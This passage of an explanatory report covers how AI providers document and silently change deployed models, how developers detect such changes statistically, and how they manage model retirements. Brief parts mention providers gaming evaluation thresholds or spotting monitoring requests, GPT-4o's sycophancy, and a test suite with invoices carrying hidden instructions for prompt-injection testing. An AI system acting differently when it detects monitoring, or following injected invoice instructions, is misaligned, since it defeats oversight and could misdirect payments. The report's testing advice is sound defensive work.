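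The companies scored an average of 16.4 out of 37 points. OpenAI had the most, with 23, followed by Cohere with 22, Anthropic with 20 and Google with 18. Meta came last with 8, though its API was not fully open during the study. Cohere has the highest percentage of applicable points, because two questions did not apply to it as a company without a comparable chatbot. The totals do little to distinguish the hosts, since six of the seven got three out of four points.

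The individual questions are more informative than the totals:

| What outsiders can find | Companies out of nine |
|---|---|
| Model names with versions or dates | 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| A documented name that always refers to the same snapshot | 5 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 |
| A public list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
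| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to match an API response to the evaluation of that model | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a specific version | 0 |

Release notes have a similar weakness. Eight of the nine companies publish them, and they cover new models and price changes quite thoroughly but are much less reliable about changes to existing models. Fewer than half of the companies document these changes (Abraham and Bucknall give the number as four in the text and three in the score beside it). Only two companies mark changes that affect safety, and only two offer a feed that software can read. The invoice firm's developers may therefore have to check the page by hand, and finding no new entry would not prove that nothing had changed.

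None of the seven companies with a comparable chatbot discloses which dated snapshot the chatbot runs. Only Mistral includes chatbot changes in its release notes for developers. These omissions would make it hard to explain gaps like those the Stanford audit found between chatbots and APIs.

### The missing link, with GPT-5 as an example

Suppose an auditor wants to check a safety score in the GPT-5 system card. The card reports scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", which are lines of models whose versions can change. In the API, the auditor finds a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI launched GPT-5 on that date, so the auditor could reasonably guess that one of the two names refers to this snapshot, but the card does not confirm it.

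An auditor has to rely on OpenAI to identify the model that is running. The API response includes a model name, but OpenAI fills in that field, and outsiders cannot check that the weights, system prompt and filters match those in the evaluation. The auditor also cannot tell which edition of the usage policy governed the tested model, because the policy applies to OpenAI's whole service.

Anthropic comes closest to reporting results for the exact model that customers get. Its newer model names refer to fixed snapshots, and the card for Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest from several internal snapshots, including some with their safeguards removed. This is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those figures do not describe the released model.

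A product team has less need than a regulator for proof that the running system matches the one that was evaluated. The invoice firm already trusts its provider with its suppliers' bank details, and would get most of the benefit if the card listed the API name of the tested snapshot, which would take the provider almost no work. Proof is harder to provide, and it matters most when someone suspects the provider of hiding a change. A content hash like Replicate's can identify files, but a hash of the weights would not reveal a change to a filter or a system prompt.

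Independent testing could partly make up for the lack of proof, but contracts can restrict it. Cohere's terms forbid using its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid certain uses by competitors. Abraham and Bucknall count these clauses as restrictions because a company could apply them to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and news reports mentioned benchmarking among the reasons.

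The count of six companies somewhat overstates the critics' case, since only one of the six bans benchmarking by name. These clauses also have the ordinary purpose of stopping rivals from using the service to build competing models. A firm that tests a model on 200 of its own invoices is unlikely to be a rival, but it should still read the terms before it publishes the results. A research group that also develops models has more reason to worry.

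### A broader index gives a different ranking

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the best-known measure of openness in the industry. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores companies on 100 indicators, many of which concern how they build their models.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports an average of 41 points among 13 companies, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM got 95, the highest score in any year, while xAI and Midjourney tied for last with 14. OpenAI lost 14 points, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter scoring may explain part of the fall, because the researchers replaced some indicators and demanded more useful information for others. But companies also cooperated less, with 74% of those contacted agreeing to submit a report in 2024 and only 30% in 2025. Six companies, including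 OpenAI and Google, scored zero on basic information about the model, such as its size and components.

The Index and the Scorecard rank companies' openness differently. Among the six companies that have been in every edition of the Index, AI21 now ranks first and OpenAI last. In the Scorecard, OpenAI has the most points and AI21 is eighth of nine. Both results can be right, because a company may explain how it trained a model but say little about later changes, or the reverse. For a team that worries about updates, the Scorecard's questions on versions and changelogs are much more useful than the overall rankings.

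The Index also goes out of date. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), the latest edition covered OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4, all of which now have several successors. A company's disclosure habits probably change more slowly than its models, but Mistral's loss of 37 points in a year suggests they can also change quickly.

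### When the law requires new documents

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to write technical documentation and keep it up to date. They must also give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Providers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and reduce serious risks as well. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. These duties began in August 2025, and the Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce them.

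A Code of Practice from July 2025 turns these duties into specific commitments that providers can sign. Signatories agree to update their documentation to reflect relevant changes, including new versions of the same model, and to keep old editions of it for ten years. A company that builds on the model can ask for the information it needs and should normally get an answer within 14 days. The invoice firm could ask about languages or known limits, but the provider doesn't have to measure how well the model reads the firm's invoices.

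The Code's chapter on the most powerful models requires a new safety report when a change seriously undermines the provider's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The change could be further training, new tools or more computing time for each answer. These reports go to the EU's AI Office, so customers don't normally see them in full. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) warns that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour this kind of private disclosure. The nonprofit tracked 13 providers and found uneven progress in what they tell the public about their models' effects.

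The EU also has a numerical threshold for modifications, but it only determines when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself. Under the Commission's guidelines, this happens if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations, the company would have to use more than 10²⁵. Fine-tuning a model on a few thousand invoices would take far less. Further training by the original provider normally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so the provider has to update its existing documentation.

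Abraham and Bucknall object that this threshold doesn't cover many changes to a deployed system, and that terms such as "material" or "substantial" change rarely come with a clear test. Changing a system prompt requires no training, yet when Anthropic used one to limit the length of Claude's answers, the score on one evaluation fell by 3%. A lawyer could plausibly argue either way on whether such a change is relevant enough to document.

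The California law SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations to publish a transparency report when they release a new model of this kind or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified". The report must include the supported languages, intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risks. A system card can serve as the report. In its September card, Anthropic lists both this law and the EU's Code among the regimes its compliance framework covers.

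In the United States, makers of medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration to approve future changes in advance. Congress allowed this in December 2022, and the agency finished its guidance for devices with AI two years later. The maker submits a plan that describes the intended changes, how it will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. For example, the maker of software that finds fractures in X-rays might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners, and promise to release the result only if it misses no more fractures than before. If the update follows the plan, the maker doesn't need to apply again.

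This works well for a device with a known purpose, because the agency and the maker can agree on what the software must still do after the change. Nobody could write such a plan for everything customers do with a foundation model, but a provider could write one for a few basic properties, such as the share of answers in valid JSON. The invoice firm would then know which failures it could rule out before running its own tests.

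### Proposals for disclosing changes

Abraham and Bucknall want to replace vague terms with three kinds of trigger. A capability trigger would require a full new evaluation if an update moved a benchmark score by more than a set amount, significantly changed how often the model refuses a fixed set of requests, or introduced a dangerous ability. A drift trigger would require the provider to update its documentation if the model's answers to a large set of prompts had changed measurably, for instance in how well they followed a required format. A component trigger would require a logged notice within a fixed period whenever the provider changed a part such as the system prompt, a filter, the routing or the amount of reasoning.

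Several earlier incidents would have set off at least one of these triggers. When GPT-4 began to put quotation marks around its code in 2023, it might still have passed a capability test, since its code had improved, but a format check would have detected the change. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in the spring of 2026 seem to fit the component trigger. One of them had a different effect from the one Anthropic intended, so a notice might have described that effect wrongly, but it would still have given users a date to compare with their own complaints.

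Companies could game any numerical threshold. A provider that knows which prompts regulators will use can keep those answers steady while others change. Abraham and Bucknall suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, and concede that neither would solve the problem completely. Companies could also stay under the threshold by making small changes. If the threshold is a drop of five points from the previous version, three updates that each lower the score by two points would add up to a six-point drop without any disclosure. Regulators could avoid this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation.

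Providers have reasons to resist disclosing more about their updates. Measuring every update costs money, and auditors could use a published threshold against the company. Providers would also lose some of their freedom to make quick fixes, such as OpenAI's fix for sycophancy in GPT-4o. Detailed notes about a safety filter could help people get around it.

These objections are stronger against the capability trigger than against the component trigger. A full evaluation can take weeks, and requiring one too often might lead providers to delay useful fixes. A dated line such as "changed the biology filter" takes minutes to write and reveals very little to an attacker. Providers could also publish it after an urgent fix. For the invoice firm, that line might explain why an invoice for laboratory reagents went through on Monday and failed on Tuesday.

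Disclosure would still depend on the provider's honesty, so Abraham and Bucknall also propose legal protection for people who benchmark models in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. Testers might have to publish their methods, work without commercial intent and notify the provider. As described, the protection would help an academic auditor more than the invoice firm, which tests for commercial reasons.

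## How can a developer tell a real change from noise?

When a provider doesn't announce a change, a developer has to look for it in the model's answers, which vary even when the model stays the same. If the firm runs the same 500 invoices through its reader in May and again in June, and the number read correctly falls from 460 to 452, the model may have got slightly worse, or the drop may be random variation.

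### Why the same input gives different answers

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software that runs a model picks each token at random, with more likely tokens picked more often. Lowering the temperature setting reduces this randomness. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer.

Models often give different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article by the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab, reports a test in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses had the same first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

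Rounding is part of the cause. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the order of addition can change the result. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because rounding removes the 0.1. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that parallel calculations on a graphics chip can give different results depending on the order in which they run. Thinking Machines Lab quotes this passage and argues that the main cause is something else. When its researchers repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip, they got exactly the same result every time.

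A server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is. To keep the chip fully occupied, the software adds numbers in a different order for small batches than for large ones. The same invoice can therefore produce slightly different token probabilities at noon and at midnight. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the answer then follows from the new token.

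In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) ran a very small model on single texts and then on batches of 32. The most probable token changed in only 62 of 32,640 cases, all among the 4.3% where the top two candidates had nearly equal scores. But one changed token is enough to make an answer different, and on arithmetic word problems 53.8% of answers differed somewhere. The effect also depended on text length. Batch size made no difference at 512 tokens but sometimes did at 384, so a developer who tested only the longer texts would wrongly conclude that the model always gives the same answer.

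These differences can affect scores. Yuan and colleagues tested models at temperature zero with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. A small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points on a 30-question mathematics competition, but only 1.04 points on a set of 500 problems. Reasoning models are especially sensitive because they write thousands of tokens before they answer, so an early change can alter the reasoning that follows.

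Providers could prevent this with software that always adds numbers in the same order. With it, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But it is slower. In another of the company's tests, a job took 26 seconds with standard software and 42 seconds with the best version of the new software. *LLM-42* (2026) argues that this approach suits commercial servers poorly, and that this may be why companies use it mostly for debugging. For now, the invoice firm should assume that its provider's answers will vary, and measure how much.

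### Error bars and the paired test

The standard error measures how much an accuracy figure would typically vary if the firm had picked other invoices. For an accuracy of p on n invoices, it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 92% on 500 invoices, it is 1.2 percentage points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from 89.6% to 94.4%. If the firm had used different invoices in May and June, the standard error of the difference would be 1.8 points, so the drop of 1.6 points would be almost no evidence of a real change.

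But the firm used the same invoices both times, so it can compare the results invoice by invoice. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this for any comparison of two models on the same questions. For answers that are either right or wrong, the usual method is McNemar's test (1947), which ignores every invoice on which the two runs agree. If the versions are equally good, each remaining invoice is as likely to have changed from right to wrong as from wrong to right.

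The same net loss of eight invoices can be weak or strong evidence of a decline, depending on how many results changed. Suppose the new version misreads 18 invoices that the old one read correctly, but correctly reads 10 that the old one misread. If each of these 28 changes were a fair coin toss, a split at least this uneven would happen about 18.5% of the time (p = 0.185), so the firm has no strong evidence of a decline. If the new version instead lost eight invoices and gained none, the chance of all eight tosses landing the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁸, or about 0.008, so luck is a poor explanation.

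These p-values are two-sided, so they count surprising gains as well as losses. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues at Amazon, 2026) uses a one-sided test to detect only declines. That would halve the p-values here, to about 0.092 and 0.004. Either choice is reasonable if the firm makes it before looking at the results.

A p-value of 0.185 doesn't show that the model is unchanged, either. With 18 losses and 10 gains, the plausible range for the change in accuracy runs from a fall of 3.7 points to a rise of 0.5. A firm that can't tolerate a fall of three points needs to test more invoices before it accepts the update.

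All these calculations assume that the invoices are independent, which is rarely true. If the 500 invoices come from 25 suppliers with 20 invoices each, a model that handles one supplier's layout poorly may fail on all 20. With a correlation of 0.3 between invoices from the same supplier, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7 times as large, and the standard error rises from 1.2 to 3.1 points. Assuming independence seems to be a common mistake. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, cites Miller's finding that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as the usual ones. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study that found that typical standard errors are 40% to 60% too small.

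The paired test has the same weakness. If all eight lost invoices come from one supplier, the firm has seen one failure eight times, and the p-value of 0.008 greatly overstates the evidence of a general decline, though the firm does know which supplier's invoices to check.

### How many invoices are enough?

The number of invoices the firm needs depends on how often the two versions disagree. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) gives a formula that, for right-or-wrong answers, works out as n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ², where n is the number of invoices, δ is the drop the firm wants to detect, and d is the share of invoices on which the versions disagree. The factor 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size and a 5% chance of a false alarm. For a drop of two points, the numbers of invoices needed are as follows.

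| Invoices on which the versions disagree | Invoices needed |
|---|---|
| 2% (all of them losses) | about 385 |
| 4% | about 780 |
| 5.6% (as with 18 losses and 10 gains) | about 1,090 |
| 10% | about 1,950 |

The firm would need about 3,200 invoices per version if it tested each version on a separate set. If it tests both on the same 500 invoices and the versions disagree on 5.6% of them, it can reliably detect only drops of about three points or more.

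Kotawala also warns about standard sample-size calculators. Three of the five methods compared gave half the correct number when a user calculated the size for two separate samples and then adjusted it for pairing in the obvious way. In Kotawala's example, a team that made this mistake would plan for 515 cases when it needed 1,028.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving effort by dropping test cases whose results never change. They ran a model ten times on a benchmark of about 12,000 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This cut the benchmark almost in half but kept 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model. The method makes sense for small technical changes to a single model, but it is riskier for a new version, which may fail on invoices that the old one always read correctly.

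### Repeating the runs

A team can also reduce noise by asking each question several times and averaging the results. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes prediction noise, which comes from a model's varying answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging reduces only prediction noise. A hundred runs on 20 invoices give a precise result for those 20 but little information about how the model handles invoices from the firm's other suppliers.

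Wang found that in paired comparisons, prediction noise is usually larger than data noise, so repeating the runs helps a lot. For example, on HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, an unpaired comparison of two models that each solve about half the problems can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing alone lowers this threshold to eight points, and pairing with repeated runs lowers it to between two and four.

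The firm can also measure its noise directly by running the same version twice, which *A Calibrated Instrument* calls a null test. Suppose 40 of the 500 invoices have a faint digit that the model reads correctly 70% of the time. Each of these has a 42% chance of giving different results in two runs, so the firm should expect about 17 disagreements even without an update. The 28 disagreements after the update are more than that, but not enough for the firm to be sure of a real change.

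A model's answers can change between identical runs even at temperature zero. When Kübler and colleagues reran the same command on 25,282 questions, 1.31% of the answers switched between right and wrong. Overall accuracy moved by 0.02 points because the gains and losses almost cancelled out. Some of the negative flips a team counts after an update may therefore be noise.

### The Reliable Change Index

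A test of the total doesn't show which invoices have really changed. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem when a patient's score on a depression questionnaire falls by five points, because the score would vary somewhat even without treatment. Their standard tool, the Reliable Change Index, divides the change by the error expected from the questionnaire alone. Cacioli applies the index to model versions, with benchmark questions in place of patients.

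The method has four steps:

1. Ask each version every question ten times, and record the share of correct answers.
2. Split the ten runs at random into two halves of five, and check how closely the halves agree across all questions. Repeat this 1,000 times to get a typical reliability r, where 1 means perfect agreement.
3. Calculate each version's measurement error as s × √(1 − r), where s is the standard deviation of the questions' scores. Combine the two versions' errors by squaring them, adding them and taking the square root.
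4. Divide each question's change in score by this combined error. A result above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement, and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

For the update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, the combined error was 0.085. A change in accuracy on a question therefore counted as real only if it was at least 0.167, which in practice means at least two more or two fewer correct answers out of ten. Of the 2,000 questions, 11.0% improved and 10.3% declined, while average accuracy rose by 1.6 points. In the update from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, 15.3% improved and 12.7% declined.

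Cacioli also compared the Llama results with single runs at temperature zero. Of the 329 questions that seemed to have changed in single runs, 25.2% showed no reliable change. Single runs missed 42.1% of the 425 questions that had reliably changed, often because the model had become less dependable on a question but got the same result on its one attempt.

The index has a serious weakness because it applies the same error estimate to every question. Results vary much more on a question that a model gets right half the time than on one it always gets right. If both versions have exactly a 50% chance on some question, two sets of ten runs will differ by at least two correct answers about half the time, and the index will wrongly show a change. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies between questions, and reports that allowing for difficulty produced even more reliable changes. But when Cacioli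 shuffled the version labels at random, the number of declines for Qwen was within the range that chance could produce. For a single invoice, an ordinary exact test is stricter. A fall from ten correct runs out of ten to five is fairly convincing (p ≈ 0.03), but a fall to six isn't (p ≈ 0.09).

Running all 500 invoices ten times on both versions takes 10,000 requests. The firm could rerun only the 28 that changed, which takes 560. It should judge them on the new runs alone, because it chose these invoices for their differing first results. The rerun would quickly separate real losses from differences caused by faint digits, but it would miss any invoice that became less reliable without failing the first time.

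### Detecting a change from outside

A paired test on hundreds of invoices is too expensive to run every hour, especially for an auditor who may want to watch many models at once. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper check that uses log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens. Some APIs return these for the five to twenty most likely tokens.

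The tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token of output with its log probabilities. The tester repeats this, say, 24 times in each of two periods, then averages each token's log probability within each period. If a token is missing from one response's list, the tester assigns it the lowest value on that list. Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.6 and −2.3 in the first period and −0.8, −1.4 and −2.2 in the second. The absolute differences are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their average is 0.2.

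This average is never exactly zero, because batching affects log probabilities too. To check whether 0.2 is unusual, the tester mixes all 48 responses, divides them at random into two groups and calculates the average difference again. The tester repeats this many times, and the p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a difference of at least 0.2. If almost none do, something about the service has probably changed.

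Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on 290 altered versions of five small open models. They made these versions by training the models on a few extra conversations, deleting some of their weights, or adding random noise. The method's AUC was 0.915, meaning it had a 91.5% chance of scoring a changed model higher than an unchanged one, compared with 50% for guessing. It could detect a single step of further training. It was hard for all the methods compared to detect changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that alters the weights much less.

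One alternative was to ask 100 algebra questions repeatedly and compare the accuracy on each, which had an AUC of 0.878. The plausible range for that figure overlaps with the range for the new method's AUC, so the new method's main advantage is its price. The other alternative was model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed. It collects 50-token answers to 25 prompts and checks whether answers from different periods differ more than answers from the same period. Its AUC was 0.670, but each method got only ten samples per prompt, and it would presumably do better with more.

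Model equality testing needs only text, which is an advantage because many endpoints don't return log probabilities. When Chauvin and colleagues tried the models on OpenRouter, which gives access to many providers, only 23% of the responding endpoints (each one model at one provider) returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes another method that works without log probabilities. It uses prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied for most likely. At temperature zero, an ordinary prompt produces the same token before and after a small change to the model, but a tied prompt produces sometimes one token and sometimes the other, and even a tiny change can break the tie.

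To find such prompts, the tester sends many random inputs three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. This took fewer than 1,500 requests for most of the commercial APIs in the study. If a prompt first gives "A" 11 times and "B" 9 times, and a week later gives "A" 20 times in a row, the model has probably changed. A change in the server's load could presumably also affect how often each answer appears, so testing several tied prompts is safer than testing one.

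| Method | What the tester needs from the API | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | Log probabilities for one token | $0.14 a year |
| Model equality testing | Text | $146 a year |
| Repeated algebra questions | Text | $332 a year |
| Tied prompts | One token of text at a temperature near zero | About a thirtieth of the next-best text-only method |

The annual figures are for hourly checks of one endpoint at the price of GPT-4.1.

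### What the monitors found

Chauvin and colleagues used log-probability tracking to check 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months. They reported a change only if the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average, a very high threshold, but still found 37 suspected changes across seven providers. None were in OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

Nobody outside the providers can confirm these changes. When the researchers asked four of the companies about earlier suspected cases, two didn't reply and two refused to give details, though one of those two, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models. The researchers find this notable because customers might expect such models to be more stable. But about four fifths of the endpoints were at providers other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure, so open-weight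 models would probably make up most of the list anyway.

A detected change may not matter to a product. In one of the 37 cases, the probabilities stayed the same and only their tokens changed, probably because the provider made a superficial change to how it splits text into tokens. Even a change that affects many answers may not lower overall accuracy. Kübler and colleagues compared two forms of 8-bit quantization that a detector could easily flag in the same way. One switched 8.71% of answers between right and wrong without lowering accuracy, while the other switched 9.03% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points.

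How much damage each error does also matters. In *RADE*, Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026) propose multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the damage it does, and setting strict limits on failures too serious to be given a damage value. If the new version gets 18 more invoice dates wrong but 10 more bank account numbers right, the firm may well be better off, even though fewer fields are correct in total.

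A detector also can't identify why the probabilities shifted, because new weights, a changed system prompt or a different chip could each be the cause. It can miss a change if the tester checks a different part of the system from the one that changed. According to Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, the faults in Claude Code were in the software around the model, so a monitor that sent "x" to the API would have found nothing. A provider could also shorten answers without affecting the first token, or recognise the monitoring requests and treat them differently. The firm can treat an alarm as a reason to rerun its invoices, but it still needs those results to decide whether anything is wrong.

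### When users notice first

A single complaint is weak evidence because random errors come in streaks. Suppose an assistant makes mistakes in 5% of its answers, and 10,000 people each ask it 20 questions a week. Even if nothing changes, about 160 of them will get at least four wrong answers in a given week. Some will reasonably think the model has got worse, and they may find each other online. Those who had an unusually good week are less likely to post about it.

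Users can still complain before a test detects a problem, because they try far more inputs than a test suite contains. Anthropic's routing bug of August 2025 at first affected about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests. A test with 500 independent requests would have included about four affected requests. Even if all four answers had failed and nothing else had changed, the paired test would have given a p-value of 0.125. But a user whose conversation kept going to a faulty server could have received repeated bad answers.

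Complaints are therefore most useful when they are specific enough to test. If the clerk reports that the reader "has been bad lately", the firm can do little beyond its usual checks. But if she reports that it has been swapping the day and month on one supplier's invoices since Tuesday, the firm can run 20 other invoices from that supplier and compare the results with those saved before Tuesday. If 12 that used to be right are now wrong and none has improved, the p-value is about 0.0005, and the firm has found a problem that its monthly average might not have revealed.

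## How can a product be kept working through model updates?

When a provider announces a change in advance, the firm can test the new version before it reaches the product. Suppose the invoice reader runs on Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm requests by its snapshot name, claude-opus-4-5-20251101. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company notified developers on 23 November 2026 that this model would stop working on 22 January 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement. The firm has 60 days to test its reader on Opus 5.5 and fix whatever doesn't work.

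### How long a pinned model lasts

Pinning lets the firm choose when to switch, but only up to the retirement date. The table shows some recent retirements, with each model's age counted from its snapshot date.

| Model | Notice | Shutdown | Time to migrate | Age at shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days | 14 months |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days | almost 15 months |
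| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 183 days | 16 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days | 21 months |
| GPT Image 2 | 10 November 2026 | 10 February 2027 | 92 days | under 10 months |

Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a model, and has given between 60 and 62 days for every retirement it has announced since December 2025. Earlier in 2025, users of Claude 2 and Claude Opus 3 got about six months. Anthropic also publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, a year after release. For Opus 5.5 this is 22 September 2027.

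OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model, and at least three months for specialised variants and image models. Previews may get only two weeks. OpenAI can shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are getting three months' notice, and OpenAI doesn't give a reason on its page. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

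The recommended replacement can change during the notice period. In June 2026, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.5 to users of GPT-5, according to a post in the OpenAI forum thread *Clarification needed* (2026). By November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol. An earlier edition of OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT Image 2 to customers of its older image models in June, but five months later OpenAI announced the retirement of GPT Image 2 too.

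A firm can also depend on a retiring model through another company's software. The automation service Make warned customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail after that date. The invoice firm should ask its software suppliers which models they use. To check its own programs, it can use Anthropic's console to export a list of the models each of its API keys has called, which may reveal a forgotten script.

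A model can become unavailable long before its retirement date. According to Lawfare, the US Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. These were presumably Fable 5 and Mythos 5, released three days before the withdrawal. Pinning could not have helped a product that used either one. A firm that handled 1,000 invoices a month and had no substitute model would have had to type in about 630 invoices over those 19 days, which would take 42 hours at four minutes each.

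A provider can withdraw a pinned model unless the firm runs the model itself. If the firm downloads an open-weight model and keeps it on its own server, the weights stay the same for as long as the firm likes. The firm then has to maintain the server, and it still needs to test newer models if it wants better results.

### Writing requirements that can block an update

The firm can't learn from a retirement notice whether Opus 5.5 reads its invoices as well as Opus 4.5 does. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that developers decide in advance what a new version has to achieve. The developers write "production contracts", which are requirements with measurable limits, and group their test cases by type of risk. They run every case several times on the new version and record the results with the model name, prompt version and time. A "compatibility gate" then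 compares each group's results with its contract. If any group falls short, the team has to review the update, and may change the prompt, revise the workflow or use a fallback before testing again.

In one example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of the tests on database code, follow the required format every time and produce no security violations. Separate limits matter because an average can hide a serious loss. If each group of tests has 100 cases, and a new version passes six more database tests but four fewer format tests, its total score rises even though other software starts to reject its badly formatted output.

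Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on a small scale. They wrote 25 prompts about login functions, data checks and structured output, and entered them by hand on the Claude website three to five times for each of seven models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. The login and database functions were fairly stable, but the JSON tasks were not. Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in extra metadata, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of Python, and some models added explanations although the prompt asked for code only.

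This shows that a few specific prompts can expose differences that would break a product. It doesn't show how often real updates cause such failures, since some of the comparisons were between small and large models rather than successive versions. Chishti and colleagues also saw a database function from Sonnet 4 pass every test one day and fail one the next, and suspected a silent change. With so few runs, random variation is at least as likely an explanation. They set their limits by intuition, and acknowledge that nobody yet has a principled way to choose them or to tell whether a set of prompts covers enough.

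### Why one failed test shouldn't stop an update

A team that blocked an update whenever a single regression test failed, as teams usually do with ordinary software, would reject almost every new model. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024) tested five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 on detecting toxic text, using four prompts on 1,000 comments from the Civil Comments platform and 174 GitHub discussions. The paper treated each pair of models as a possible update and found that accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of update, prompt and dataset. In 87.9% of the cases where accuracy rose, the new model still got something wrong that the old one had got right.

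They recommend that teams set limits for groups of similar cases, which they call slices, rather than for single cases or the whole set. For example, toxic discussions made up 42.5% of the GitHub dataset but 90% of the losses, so a website that relied on the newer models might have let more abuse through without a large change in overall accuracy.

Teams also need to record and test the prompt along with the model. On the general comments, a detailed instruction was the best of the four prompts for the first four models, reaching 93.8% with one of them. On the fifth model it scored 73.3%, while a short instruction with two examples scored 82.0%. A team that tested the fifth model only with its old prompt would have underestimated the model. Because even an unchanged model's answers vary, a test should fail only if a group's results get worse by more than chance would explain.

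Only 41 of the 1,000 general comments were toxic, so a program that called every comment harmless would have scored 95.9% accuracy, better than any model with any prompt in the study. Accuracy on this dataset therefore mostly reflects how often a model wrongly flags harmless comments. The invoice firm could be misled in a similar way if it counted all errors together, because only a rare fraudulent invoice shows the wrong bank account.

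It might therefore divide a suite of 500 invoices as follows.

| Risk | Test invoices | Condition for adopting a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Payment to the wrong account | 60 with a changed account number or a hidden instruction | The product stops every payment |
| Wrong data in the accounts | 360 ordinary invoices from all suppliers | At most 3% have a wrong field, and no supplier gets clearly worse |
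| Invented data | 40 without a due date | The model supplies a date for at most one |
| Refusals | 40 for laboratory supplies | The model refuses at most two |
| Unreadable output | All 500 | Every answer is valid JSON |

Even a perfect result on 60 invoices is compatible with a true failure rate of almost 5%. That is too high when a failure could send money to the wrong account, so the firm should keep checking account numbers against its own records and use the suite to test whether the whole product stops such payments.

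### Moving the prompts

If the firm had set the temperature to zero to make the old model's answers more consistent, every request in its first run of the suite on Opus 5.5 would return an error. Anthropic no longer accepts a non-default temperature for Claude 4.7 and later models, and advises developers to guide the model through the prompt instead.

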